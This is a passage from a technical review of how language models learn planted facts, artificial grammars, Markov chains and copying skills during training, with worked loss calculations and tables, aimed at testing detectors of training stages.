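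Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but their formula is logarithmic. Under it, the gain from an exposure falls linearly with log *t* and reaches zero after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. From this they draw one of their main conclusions, suggesting that facts have a "learnability threshold". A model would never learn a fact that appears less often than this, however long it trained, because it would forget each exposure before the next. Under a true power law, some of each gain would always remain, so there would be no such threshold. Their measurements end at 1,500 steps, far too early to distinguish the two formulas.

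Models can lose planted text completely, as Wei and colleagues found with passages planted only in the first quarter of training. How fast they lose it depends on the set-up. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, complete loss was projected to take about 1/37 as many tokens, but slightly less than half as many steps. They also reset the optimiser for that test, so batch size may not account for all of the difference.

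Sources disagree about whether a checkpoint's age affects how well it learns new facts. Chang and colleagues found jumps of about the same size after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion training tokens, even with the learning rate held constant. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) reports that later OLMo checkpoints acquire less new knowledge and forget more. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that, across six models, those trained on more tokens per parameter generally gained less from new text, with one exception, though the models also differed in architecture and data. These findings could all be true if later checkpoints show equally large jumps but retain less. A lag measured at one checkpoint may therefore not hold at another.

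The sawtooth also makes the lag hard to define. Chang and colleagues never tested whether the model would produce the right answer, so their runs have insertion steps but no acquisition steps. Suppose an experimenter sets the criterion at a gain of 1 nat, each exposure adds 0.5 nats, and each gain then fades separately along the line above.

| Exposure | Step | Gain at the peak (nats) | Gain just before the next exposure (nats) |
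|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 200 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 300 | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 400 | 1.53 | 1.24 |

The gain first passes 1 nat after the exposure at step 200, then drops back below it. It passes 1 nat again after step 300 and stays above it until some time after the exposures end. The lag is therefore about 200 steps if measured to the first crossing and 300 if measured to the second. Measuring the gain just before each exposure is safer because it counts only what the model has retained.

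### The plateau before recall

A model trained from scratch behaves quite differently. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models, most with 44 million parameters, only on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The team worded every biography anew from a stock of sentence templates. For each person, they kept some templates out of training, so a model couldn't answer correctly in those templates just by memorising a sentence.

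They also calculated the best loss a model could reach without knowing anything about individuals. If a person's field of study is equally likely to be any of 100 subjects, that loss is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A model that reaches a lower loss must have learned something about particular people.

Training went through three phases. First, the models quickly learned which values each attribute can take, and the loss fell to the calculated level. The loss then stayed there, with accuracy close to zero. Finally, the models began to connect people with their attributes, and both loss and accuracy improved. The same phases appeared at other learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and even in a model without attention. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a similar sequence in a different synthetic task.

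The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people. Each training step covers a fixed number of biographies, so doubling the population halves how often each person comes up. The plateau therefore ended after roughly the same number of exposures per person. Zucchet and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has to see several biographies of someone before it can detect that the attributes belong to that person.

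The plateau became shorter when some people appeared more often than others, even though the total number of biographies was unchanged. Results were best when the *i*-th person's frequency was proportional to *i*^−α, with α between 0.6 and 0.8. More uneven distributions were worse, probably because the models overfitted to the most frequent people.

The models were changing internally during the plateau. To show this, Zucchet and colleagues saved copies of a reference model at various steps and then trained a second model from the same starting parameters. They replaced its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier tokens, with those of a saved copy. The second model learned faster when the patterns came from later in the plateau, and it had no plateau when they came from after it. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model.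 At those steps, the reference model attended mostly to the words that indicate the type of attribute and little to the name.

During the plateau, attention shifted to the name. This lets the model look up what it has stored about a person, and lets training use errors in the answer to correct what is stored under that name. In this case the formation step clearly comes before the acquisition step, so a detector that raised an alarm during the plateau could give advance warning of acquisition.

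This probably explains why Chang and colleagues saw no plateau. Their earliest checkpoint had already trained on about 170 billion tokens of ordinary text, which is full of facts about people and places, so it presumably had a working recall mechanism. Their results were smooth except at the smaller model's earliest checkpoint, where the curves fluctuated so much that the forgetting line mostly didn't fit.

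Zucchet and colleagues also trained a model on one population, then continued training on new people only. Within a few hundred steps the model had forgotten much about the old population and learned very little about the new one. Mixing in old biographies prevented only part of the loss. The attention patterns, however, hardly changed. The recall mechanism remained while new associations overwrote the stored facts, so a detector could register a large change in behaviour here even though no new mechanism had formed.

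### What counts as learning a fact

The step at which a model acquires a fact depends heavily on how the experimenter tests for it. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on biographies of invented people and tested whether it got the first token of each answer right. With one biography per person, the model scored 96% on the training wording and 15% on new wording. With five, it scored about 95% on both. If acquisition were defined as reaching 80% accuracy, the model trained on single biographies would have an acquisition step only when tested on the training wording.

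Their explanation starts from a one-layer model, in which a token receives more attention the more it narrows down the answer. If each template appears with only a few people, its words help predict the answer, so the model relies on them. Attention moves to the name when each template appears with many different answers, because then only the name is informative.

In *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset of invented events, models improved least at answering questions when they trained on plain lists of the facts and more when they trained on varied documents, although the lists stated the facts more directly. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates recalling a fact from recognising it and finds that the two abilities emerge at different points in training. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, as soon as models had learned about some people, they also gave confident wrong answers about people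 they had never seen. A confident answer therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned a fact, so an experimenter should keep some invented people out of training and require correct answers.

### Thresholds in dose and model size

Models normally have to learn planted facts while also training on a natural mixture of text. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models with the Pythia architecture from scratch. The mixing ratio *r* is the share of tokens that come from the biographies. Only exact answers count as correct, and random guessing scores 0.44%.

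At a fixed ratio and 32 billion tokens of training, small models learned almost nothing about the invented people. Above a certain size, accuracy quickly rose past 60%, and the lower the ratio, the larger the model had to be. The ratio itself had a similar threshold. These are the average results of three runs at each ratio, with a 70-million-parameter model and 320,000 invented people:

| Mixing ratio | Accuracy after 32 billion tokens |
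|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

Gu and colleagues call this a phase transition, and it also appears in the loss, so the all-or-nothing scoring did not create it. But the transition is between runs. Each row of the table gives the final score of separate runs, so the table doesn't show whether accuracy rose suddenly in any of them. A stage detector analyzes one run at a time and cannot detect this kind of threshold. The threshold does determine whether a run will contain anything for the detector to find, and how long that will take to appear.

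More training barely helped below the threshold. At a ratio of 0.2, accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, when the model had seen each person about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues then measured how many steps a model needs to reach a given accuracy. As the ratio *r* fell, the number of steps grew in proportion to 1/*r* until *r* reached about 0.4, as expected if only the number of exposures mattered. Below that, it grew exponentially or faster.

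Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it wherever it reduces the loss most. Suppose that a fully trained model can store *M* bits, and that each fact comes up with probability *p* within the biographies. Using one more bit for facts lowers the average loss by *r* · *p*. The loss on web text, as a function of capacity, follows the curve *C* + *A* · *M*^−α, so using one more bit there lowers the average loss by

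(1 − *r*) · *A* · α · *M*^−(α+1).

This second quantity shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text. The value of a bit spent on facts stays the same. In a small model, web text is the better use of every bit and the facts get none. They become worth storing where the two quantities are equal, which for small ratios gives

*r*_threshold ∝ 1 / (*p* · *M*^(α+1)).

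The threshold is sharp because all the facts are equally frequent, so they all become worth storing at the same point.

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues varied how often different people appeared and looked for the lowest frequency at which models still learned them. The formula predicts that this frequency is inversely proportional to model size to the power 1.28, and they measured an exponent of 1.15, which is reasonably close. However, the theory describes a model that has finished learning, so it explains why a model would not learn facts below the threshold but not how many steps it takes to learn those above it.

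### A worked example

The 70-million-parameter runs show how much a moderate change in dose can affect the lag. Each batch held 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so 32 billion tokens took about 30,500 steps. The biographies were in the data from the start, so the insertion step is zero. This example assumes an acquisition criterion of 40% accuracy.

At a ratio of 0.4, the runs ended at 40.4% on average. The acquisition step, and therefore the lag, was about 30,500. At a ratio of 0.25, the runs ended at 0.8% and had no acquisition step.

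Gu and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the ratios from 0.3 upwards, in which the number of steps needed is proportional to e^(1.51/*r*). On this curve, lowering the ratio from 0.4 to 0.25 multiplies the number of steps by e^(1.51 × (4 − 2.5)), or nearly ten. They found that the true number at 0.25 was more than twice what the curve predicts, which puts the lag above half a million steps.

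| | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per person by step 30,500 | about 250 | about 400 |
| Accuracy at step 30,500 | 0.8% | 40.4% |
| Lag for a criterion of 40% | over 500,000 steps (estimate) | about 30,500 steps |

A detector that reported nothing in the first 30,500 steps at the lower ratio would be correct, at least about the biographies. The date for the higher ratio is less exact. Individual runs varied by about 3 percentage points, so some would have missed the criterion. The score was also measured at the end of the run, after the learning rate had been falling for the last tenth of training, so a longer run could score lower at the same step.

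A ratio of 0.4 is far too high for a plant that should not affect the rest of training. In a 410-million-parameter model, a ratio of 0.3 lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks by 2 percentage points. But the threshold is lower when each fact appears more often, so the experimenter can use a lower ratio by planting fewer facts. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-parameter model at a ratio of 0.2, keeping the number of planted tokens fixed. Accuracy was 0.4% with 1.28 million people, 1.2% with 800,000, and 39.8% with 720,000.

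The same reasoning suggests how much data a small set of planted facts would need. In the 70-million-parameter runs, learning began at a ratio of about 0.3 with 320,000 people, or roughly a millionth of the tokens per person. At that frequency, 1,000 people would need only about 0.1% of the data, close to the share that Bordt and Pawelczyk used for their reasoning problems. This estimate assumes that the capacity argument holds for so small a set, which is worth checking in a pilot run.

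### What a planted fact can calibrate

Planted facts are well suited to testing whether a method can identify when a model was trained on something. The effect of a single exposure starts at a known step and peaks within about 50 steps, so an alarm several hundred steps after the exposure is too late. This test also needs the control run with unrelated text.

Researchers can also use planted texts to measure the smallest signal a method can detect. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so any method can be tested at each number of exposures and compared with simpler measurements. In their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss on Wikipedia passages was measurably lower after 4 exposures, but a test of whether the model could reproduce the passages word for word showed a difference only after 16. A detector that needs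 256 exposures is therefore much less sensitive than computing the loss on the planted text, although it may still be useful if it works without knowing which text to check.

A planted fact can't test whether a detector would notice a new general mechanism forming. If the model already recalls facts, a planted fact is stored using the existing mechanism, and a detector built to find new mechanisms should ignore it. If facts are planted from the first step, the recall mechanism would form during the run, but the ordinary facts in the natural mixture would probably produce it anyway, in the twin run as well, so one could infer little about the plant from when it formed.

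## Artificial grammars and Markov chains with calculable stages

An artificial language can force a model to build a new mechanism, which planted facts rarely do. The experimenter writes the language's rules, so they can calculate the lowest loss a model could reach if it knew all, some or none of them. If the loss levels off at one of these values during training, the model has probably learned only the rules that value assumes. Zucchet and colleagues similarly calculated the loss of a model that knows nothing about individual people.

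### A chain with two symbols

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Suppose a chain has two symbols, A and B. After an A, the next symbol is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After a B, both are equally likely.

Over a long sequence, the chain must move from A to B as often as it moves back. If π is the share of As, then 0.1π = 0.5(1 − π), so π = 5/6. This is enough to calculate the average loss of three strategies.

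| Strategy | Calculation | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: treat A and B as equally likely | ln 2 | 0.693 |
| Single-symbol: predict A with probability 5/6 every time | −(5/6) ln(5/6) − (1/6) ln(1/6) | 0.451 |
| Pair statistics: use the current symbol | (5/6) × 0.325 + (1/6) × 0.693 | 0.386 |

In the last row, 0.325 is the average loss after an A (−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1), and 0.693 is the loss after a B. No strategy can achieve an average loss below 0.386, because earlier symbols give no further information about the next one.

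The experimenter therefore knows before training that a model which learns the frequencies first and the pairs later should plateau at 0.451. They can also fix the acquisition criterion in advance, for instance at 0.418, halfway between the last two levels. Since they know the true probability of each next symbol, they can compute the model's expected loss directly, which is less noisy than scoring it on the symbol that was sampled.

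### A different chain in every sequence

A model trained on a single Markov chain only has to store a few transition probabilities. If every sequence comes from a different chain, the model has to infer the probabilities from the sequence itself, which requires a more interesting mechanism.

The levels become averages over all the chains. If the probabilities of moving from A to B and from B to A are each drawn at random between 0 and 1, the three levels are 0.693, about 0.564 and about 0.480. The last two assume that the model knows the chain's exact frequencies. In practice it has to estimate them, so the achievable loss is higher, especially early in a sequence. With *k* symbols, the best estimate of the probability that *j* follows *i* is

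(*c*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*N*ᵢ + *k*),

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the number of times *j* has followed *i* so far and *N*ᵢ is the number of times anything has. If A has been followed by A seven times and by B once, the estimate for another A is 8/10.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on this task, mostly with two or three symbols and sequences of 100. In models with two attention layers, the loss quickly fell to the single-symbol level, stayed near it for a long time, and then dropped rapidly, almost to the best achievable value.

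Different strategies can have the same loss, so the team also compared the models' predictions with those of each strategy. During the plateau, the predictions were much closer to those of the single-symbol strategy. At the second drop, they shifted from it towards pair statistics. By the end of training, the models had a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second. This induction head averages over all earlier occurrences of the current symbol, so the task reproduces on a small scale the transition that Olsson and colleagues found in language models.

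Ten runs with different seeds went through the same stages but reached the second drop at different times. Shortly before the drop, a characteristic pattern appeared in the first layer's position weights, so here too the mechanism started to form before the behaviour changed. The plateau is recognisable only if the levels are far enough apart. With more symbols, the team had to lengthen the sequences to 200 to make the single-symbol phase visible.

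Models with one attention layer never got past the single-symbol level, even with eight times as much training. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) cites a proof that a one-layer model would have to be exponentially wider than a two-layer model to do this task. It also proves that two layers with one attention head each are enough for chains of any order *k*, in which the next symbol depends on the previous *k* symbols.

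Training may not find a solution even when a model can represent it. When Edelman and colleagues made each symbol depend on the previous two, models with three heads per layer learned the task, progressing from uniform guessing to single symbols, then pairs, then triples. Models with a single head stopped at pairs. The proof that a model can represent the solution uses components that these attention-only models lacked, so either the architecture or the training could explain the failure.

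Edelman and colleagues also tested whether the single-symbol strategy is a useful step towards pair statistics. Suppose that A and B each repeat with probability 0.9. Both symbols are then equally common, so their frequencies don't help prediction and the single-symbol level rises to 0.693, the same as for guessing. Pair statistics still reach 0.325. Models trained on data close to this learned the pair strategy much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original mixture of chains, so the single-symbol strategy apparently delays learning of the pair strategy.

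This is useful for testing detectors because an experimenter can change when the mechanism forms without changing the mechanism or the architecture. If a detector responds to the mechanism, its alarm should come earlier in runs where the simpler strategy is useless.

### Why training waits at a plateau

To use pair statistics, the first layer has to learn which earlier position matters. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that gradient descent can find this position in a simplified two-layer transformer. In the paper's task, each symbol depends on one earlier symbol, its parent, and the model has to learn where the parent is. In a Markov chain, the parent is the previous symbol.

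They calculated how strongly the gradient pushes the first layer to attend from one position to each earlier one. For the parent, the push is proportional to a measure of how much two symbols reveal about each other, called the χ² mutual information:

*I* = Σ *P*(*a*, *b*)² / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) − 1.

The sum runs over all pairs of values, *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two symbols take the values *a* and *b*, and *I* is zero if the symbols are independent. More distant symbols affect the current one only through its parent, and information can only be lost at each step, so the push towards the parent is always the strongest. For the two-symbol chain with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the push is 0.16 towards the previous symbol, 0.064 towards the one two back and 0.026 towards the one three back.

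Attention to the parent therefore grows fastest, until the first layer attends to almost nothing else. Training the second layer then makes the model look up what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Nichani and colleagues prove that the loss ends close to its minimum, which is the average entropy of the chains, and that the trained model also works on chains unlike those it was trained on.

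Their formula also helps to explain the plateau. The gradient in the first layer is multiplied by a number that measures how well the second layer already matches a symbol to other copies of itself. Nichani and colleagues start this number at a small positive value. If it were zero, the first layer would receive no gradient. Edelman and colleagues found something similar in their own simplified model, where the first layer starts to find the right position only after the second has moved towards its solution. The single-symbol strategy needs neither layer, whereas each layer is of little use until the other partly works.

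*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) adds that these simpler strategies lie near stationary points of the loss, where the gradient almost vanishes and training slows. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) finds that during early plateaus models tend to repeat tokens and their internal representations become very similar. A detector that reads activations could therefore pick up a signal while the loss is flat.

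None of this predicts at which step an ordinary transformer will leave the plateau. Nichani and colleagues train one layer at a time and hold most of the weights at zero. These simplifications make the proof possible, but they remove the interaction between layers that would determine the timing.

### Grammars

Markov chains only have short-range rules. A context-free grammar can link distant words, because it builds sentences by repeatedly replacing symbols. One rule might replace "sentence" with "subject verb", and another "subject" with "adjective noun". In a probabilistic grammar, each rule has a fixed probability. The replacements form a tree of hidden symbols above each sentence, and a model that has learned only the lowest rules can't use information from further up the tree.

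*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) calculated the loss levels for random grammars of this kind. Each hidden symbol turns into two or three symbols on the level below, and the model has to predict the last token of the sentence. Each level has *v* = 8 symbols, and the rules use a fraction *f* = 1/4 of all possible pairs and triples.

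Pure guessing costs ln 8, or 2.08 nats. If the last three tokens always came from a single three-symbol rule, the two tokens before the last would leave about *vf* = 2 candidates, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But the last two tokens may instead come from a two-symbol rule and just happen to follow an unrelated token. A model that can't tell these cases apart has a loss of about

ln(*vf*) + (1 − *f*) ln 2 = 1.21 nats.

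During training, the loss first settled near 1.21, then fell to 0.69, and then reached two lower levels as the model learned rules further up the tree. Parley computed those levels by running the best possible parser with only some of the rules.

Parley also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the hidden symbols from the model's activations. At each later stage, the probes could read another hidden symbol that the model needed for that stage. This supports the interpretation of the levels with evidence other than the loss. It doesn't establish whether the representation formed before the loss fell, because the probes used only one checkpoint per stage, at steps 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152.

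A model may also fail to reach a level that can be calculated. Parley couldn't get three-layer transformers to the final level even after about ten million steps, although six-layer models reached it. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026), which introduced these grammars, cites a more extreme case, in which the rules are chosen to remove the correlations relevant to the task. Learning then becomes virtually impossible, however low the best achievable loss is.

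The same type of calculation works for hidden variables other than grammatical ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained models on pairs of made-up facts. With probability ρ, both facts in a pair were true, and otherwise both had random answers. A model that works out from the first fact which case it is in can predict the second answer better. When there are many possible answers, the gain is

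−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ),

which is 0.69 nats for ρ = 0.5, 0.50 for 0.8 and 0.06 for 0.99. The models memorised the facts first and only later learned to separate true pairs from false ones. By changing ρ, an experimenter could make the second improvement large or small and find out how small a transition a detector can still pick up.

### Predicting when a model generalises

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues combined a grammar with type constraints. The grammar generates sentences as sequences of parts of speech, such as "adjective subject verb". The type constraints limit which words can appear together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language had 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes, and a noun could only take properties from its own class.

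The models learned to produce grammatical sentences within about 100 training steps. At around step 1,000, just as grammaticality reached its maximum, they suddenly learned which verbs go with which subjects and objects, going from almost no correct sentences to almost all. Their accuracy on descriptions, such as "the fire was large", was still barely above the 10% expected from picking one of the ten classes at random. It later rose to between 30% and 35%. Memorising the training pairs would have given at most 20%, so the models must have inferred some valid pairings of nouns and properties that they had never seen.

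The models also trained on two other tasks, one of which was to unscramble sentences. Performance on these tasks rose shortly after the models learned each type of rule. A detector that reported a new stage whenever a task improved would therefore count the same underlying change several times.

Lubana and colleagues used percolation theory, which describes how separate clusters in a network merge, to predict when models start to generalise to new descriptions. They treated each noun and property as a point, and drew a line between two points when the model had seen them together. If "man" and "lawyer" both occur with "walks", and "man" also occurs with "stoic", a path connects "lawyer" to "stoic", and the model could infer that a lawyer can be stoic.

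With few lines, there are only small clusters and little to infer. For |*E*| nouns and |*K*| properties, a single large cluster starts to form when the fraction of possible lines present reaches about

*p*_c = 1 / √(|*E*| · |*K*|).

A class with 90 nouns and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, but the threshold is only about 400 pairs. New pairs appear in training at a steady rate, so the number of steps needed should grow in proportion to √|*K*|, doubling when the number of properties quadruples.

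When the team varied the number of descriptive properties, the transition in descriptions moved as predicted, while the times at which the models learned the grammar and the verb constraints did not change. The transition in unscrambling descriptive sentences moved in proportion to |*K*|^1.5, and the exponent rose to nearly 2 when the team doubled the number of nouns. They cannot explain this scaling. The theory therefore predicts how the timing shifts for learning one structure, but not for learning to use that structure in another task. It also doesn't predict the absolute time of a transition, because it doesn't specify how often a model has to see a pair before the pair counts as connected.

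### One loss curve, several skills

Calculating every level is difficult in a richer task, but the experimenter can still test each skill separately. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on sequences of facts about mathematical groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, such as adding hours on a clock. Each sequence listed 200 facts such as "kb = i", written with 16 symbols. The symbols' meanings changed from one sequence to the next, so the model couldn't memorise the answers.

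The first level is easy to calculate. Each fact has five tokens, counting the comma, and two of them, the equals sign and the comma, are always the same. Guessing uniformly among all 18 tokens gives a loss of ln 18, or 2.89 nats. A model that has learned only the positions of those two tokens, and guesses uniformly among the other 16 elsewhere, has an average loss of (3/5) ln 16, or 1.66 nats.

After that, several methods may give the same answer, so Todd and colleagues built a test set meant to isolate each method. They ran these tests at every checkpoint and compared the results with the loss curve.

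| Order | Skill | How it developed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Placing equals signs and commas | Sharp drop in loss |
| 2 | Predicting only symbols from the right group | Soon afterwards |
| 3 | Copying an earlier fact, then also using it in reverse order | Sharp drop in loss |
| 4 | Recognising the element that changes nothing, and ruling out impossible answers | Gradual, both at once |
| 5 | Combining several facts through the associative law | Last, with only about 60% accuracy |

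The order was the same across seeds and settings. The two skills in the fourth row developed without a sharp transition, so a detector that reports nothing at that point may be working correctly. For the third row, the team swapped activations between sequences and found that a single attention head was mainly responsible for both types of copying. Behavioural tests would show two acquisition steps here, while a detector of new mechanisms might reasonably report one formation step.

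### When the stages disappear

A calculated level is where a plateau would be if the model stopped there, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that the model will stop. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, trained transformers to predict the last token of four-token sentences. They used the grammar's rules to compute exactly how well a model could predict that token given only the token just before it, and given all three earlier tokens.

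In dense grammars, where each symbol has many usable rules, the loss stopped at the first of these levels. With a vocabulary of 48 tokens, it stayed there while the number of steps grew roughly a thousandfold, then fell to the second. In sparse grammars, where each symbol has only a few usable rules, the loss fell straight to the second level. The gap between the levels was relatively larger in the sparse grammar, so having nothing left to learn can't explain the missing plateau.

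They also measured how the timing depends on the vocabulary size *V*, dating each stage to the point where the loss had fallen halfway.

| Grammar | Stage | Steps grow in proportion to | Effect of doubling *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Using the previous token | *V* | 2 times as long |
| Dense | Using all three tokens | *V*³ | 8 times as long |
| Sparse | Both at once | √*V* | 1.4 times as long |

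For the first and third rows, they could derive the growth rate from a simpler model that learns a table of which token follows which. In a sparse grammar, only one example in *V* affects a given row of the table. This shrinks the average gradient by a factor of *V* but its random noise by only √*V*. The optimiser Adam divides its updates by the size of the noise, so learning takes √*V* times as long. Plain gradient descent lacks this scaling, so the time would grow with *V* in sparse grammars and *V*² in dense ones. The optimiser therefore changes when the stages occur but not their calculated levels.

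The exponent also depends on the criterion for dating a stage. It rose from about 1 to 1.45 when they dated the first stage in dense grammars to the point where only 10% of the drop remained. Two experimenters with different criteria could therefore disagree about how much a larger vocabulary delays learning.

Some grammars don't produce stages. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, studied grammars made up of smaller "subgrammars". They proved that a model's excess loss over the minimum equals the sum of its excess losses on the subgrammars, each averaged over the contexts in which that subgrammar appears. Small transformers reduced their loss on all the subgrammars together instead of mastering the simple ones first.

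Schulz and colleagues note that earlier studies that found stages used grammars without recursion and trained models to predict only the last token, whereas their own models predicted every token. That can't be the whole explanation, since the models of Todd and colleagues also trained on every token and still learned in stages. It may matter more whether one part of the task depends on another. Several of the subgrammars appear side by side in a sentence, so the model can learn one without the others, whereas an induction head needs both of its layers.

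The experimenter should therefore do a pilot run with the artificial language to check that its stages appear. If they do, the calculation gives the height of each plateau, and the plateaus come in order from highest to lowest because the loss is falling, but the experimenter still has to measure when each stage occurs.

### Adding natural text

The training runs described here used only artificial data, so all of the models' capacity was available for it. When artificial data is mixed with web text, the two compete for capacity, and Gu and colleagues showed that this can keep a small model from learning almost any of the planted facts. The same competition might keep a model from learning a grammar, although a grammar's rules take far less capacity to store than thousands of separate facts. Some researchers avoid the competition by training on a grammar before any natural text.

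Training on natural text can also remove a stage. If the model has already formed induction heads by the time Markov chains first appear in the data, the plateau at the single-symbol level might be short or absent.

In a mixture, the calculated loss levels apply only to the planted text, and only once the model can recognise which language it is reading. The experimenter can check them by testing each checkpoint on fresh sequences from the artificial language. They would be almost invisible in the overall training loss. If the two-symbol chain made up 0.1% of the tokens, the move from single-symbol to pair statistics would lower the average loss by about 0.00006 nats.

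## Copying and rule tasks mixed into natural text

The onset of a general skill, such as copying a string or following a rule stated in the prompt, is harder to date when the skill is planted in ordinary text, because the text also teaches some of it. Names, phrases and lines of code recur within documents, so a model learns to copy from natural text even without planted examples. Planted examples might make the model learn to copy earlier, strengthen a mechanism that was forming anyway, or build a separate one. Success on the planted task is evidence about natural transitions only if the planted and natural mechanisms are alike.

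### Adding copies to the data

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, planted copying to see whether it would improve in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Each of their snippets consisted of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. A second version repeated the tokens in reverse order, and a third chose the direction by coin flip. Before each natural example, their program inserted a snippet with probability

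*m*(*t*) = *m*₀ · (1 − *t*/*T*),

where *t* is the number of natural tokens the model has seen and *T* is the number planned for the whole run. They set *m*₀ to 0.5, so a snippet preceded half of the examples at the start and almost none at the end. They kept the number of steps and the sequence length fixed, which means that the snippets displaced natural text.

They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, using three seeds for each condition. To find induction heads in the finished models, they presented 500 random tokens twice and measured where each head attended during the second copy. A head's score is the average of *a*ᵢ over the sequence, where *a*ᵢ is the share of attention that the *i*-th token of the second copy gives to token *i* + 1 of the first. A head that always gives all its attention to that token scores 1.

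In the two smaller models, training with snippets put the strongest induction heads two or three layers closer to the input and gave slightly more heads a positive score. At 1 billion parameters, however, twelve heads had a positive score in the model trained on natural text alone, compared with six in the best model trained with snippets. Sabry and Belz summarise their results as a reliable increase in induction activity, but that describes only the smaller sizes. They examined the heads only at the end of training, so we know when the snippets were inserted but not when the heads formed.

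The snippets did not improve in-context learning. On standard benchmarks, all the 1-billion-parameter models scored about 24%. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking the first item in a list, the model trained on natural text alone scored 20.0%, and those trained with snippets scored between 14.7% and 15.2%.

To test whether the models relied on their induction heads, Sabry and Belz switched off the highest-scoring 2% in each layer, then the same number of random heads. The table gives the relative change in the score on the 19 tasks.

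| Parameters | Natural text only: induction heads off | Natural text only: random heads off | Forward snippets: induction heads off | Forward snippets: random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

They conclude that natural text produces induction heads the model depends on, while snippets produce more redundant ones. The table supports this only weakly. The smallest models scored about 5% before any heads were switched off, and switching off random heads raised one of those scores by 17%, so their results are noisy. At 500 million parameters, the difference between the effects of switching off induction heads and random heads is larger in the model trained with snippets (14.1 points against 10.4), which is the opposite of what the conclusion implies.

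The model trained on reversed snippets, which contained just as many random tokens but no forward copying, did as badly as the others, at 14.7%. In preliminary runs with the smallest model and *m*₀ at 0.25, forward and reversed snippets each produced three strong induction heads, compared with two without snippets. Much of what changed may therefore be due to losing natural text or adding random strings, and Sabry and Belz accept that the displacement of natural text could explain part of the change.

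The dose was heavy. Forward snippets raised the loss on held-out natural text by about 0.17 nats in the smallest model and 0.06 in the largest, whereas Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten experiments together raised it by about 0.001. More snippets did not produce more induction heads. When *m*₀ was 1, the smallest model ended with one strong head. Anyone using copy snippets to test a detector would need a much lower dose and a control run with random strings that never repeat.

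Planting a task also doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the mechanism the experimenter has in mind. Sabry and Belz's scores for heads that copy backwards stayed close to zero, even in models trained on reversed snippets. However, they measured these scores on spans repeated in the original order, so they could have missed a mechanism that works only on reversed text.

### Taking copying out of the loss

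Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran the opposite experiment. Their method, HAPAX, leaves the text unchanged but ignores the loss wherever an induction head could have predicted the token. If "New York" appears twice in a passage, the second "York" stays in the model's input, but the model gets no training signal for predicting it. The loss omits position *j* if the pair of tokens at *j* − 1 and *j* occurred earlier in the context, which was the case for 31.7% of positions.

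The HAPAX model has 1 billion parameters and was trained this way for 19,900 steps. A normal model was trained from the same starting parameters. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 attention heads rose quickly to induction scores above 80% early in training. In the HAPAX model, only one head reached that level, and it took about 1,800 steps. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random strings was 66% lower than the normal model's.

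Şahin and colleagues also trained a third model, removing as many positions from its loss as they had for the HAPAX model but choosing them at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random strings with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model's low accuracy therefore comes from which positions were removed, not how many.

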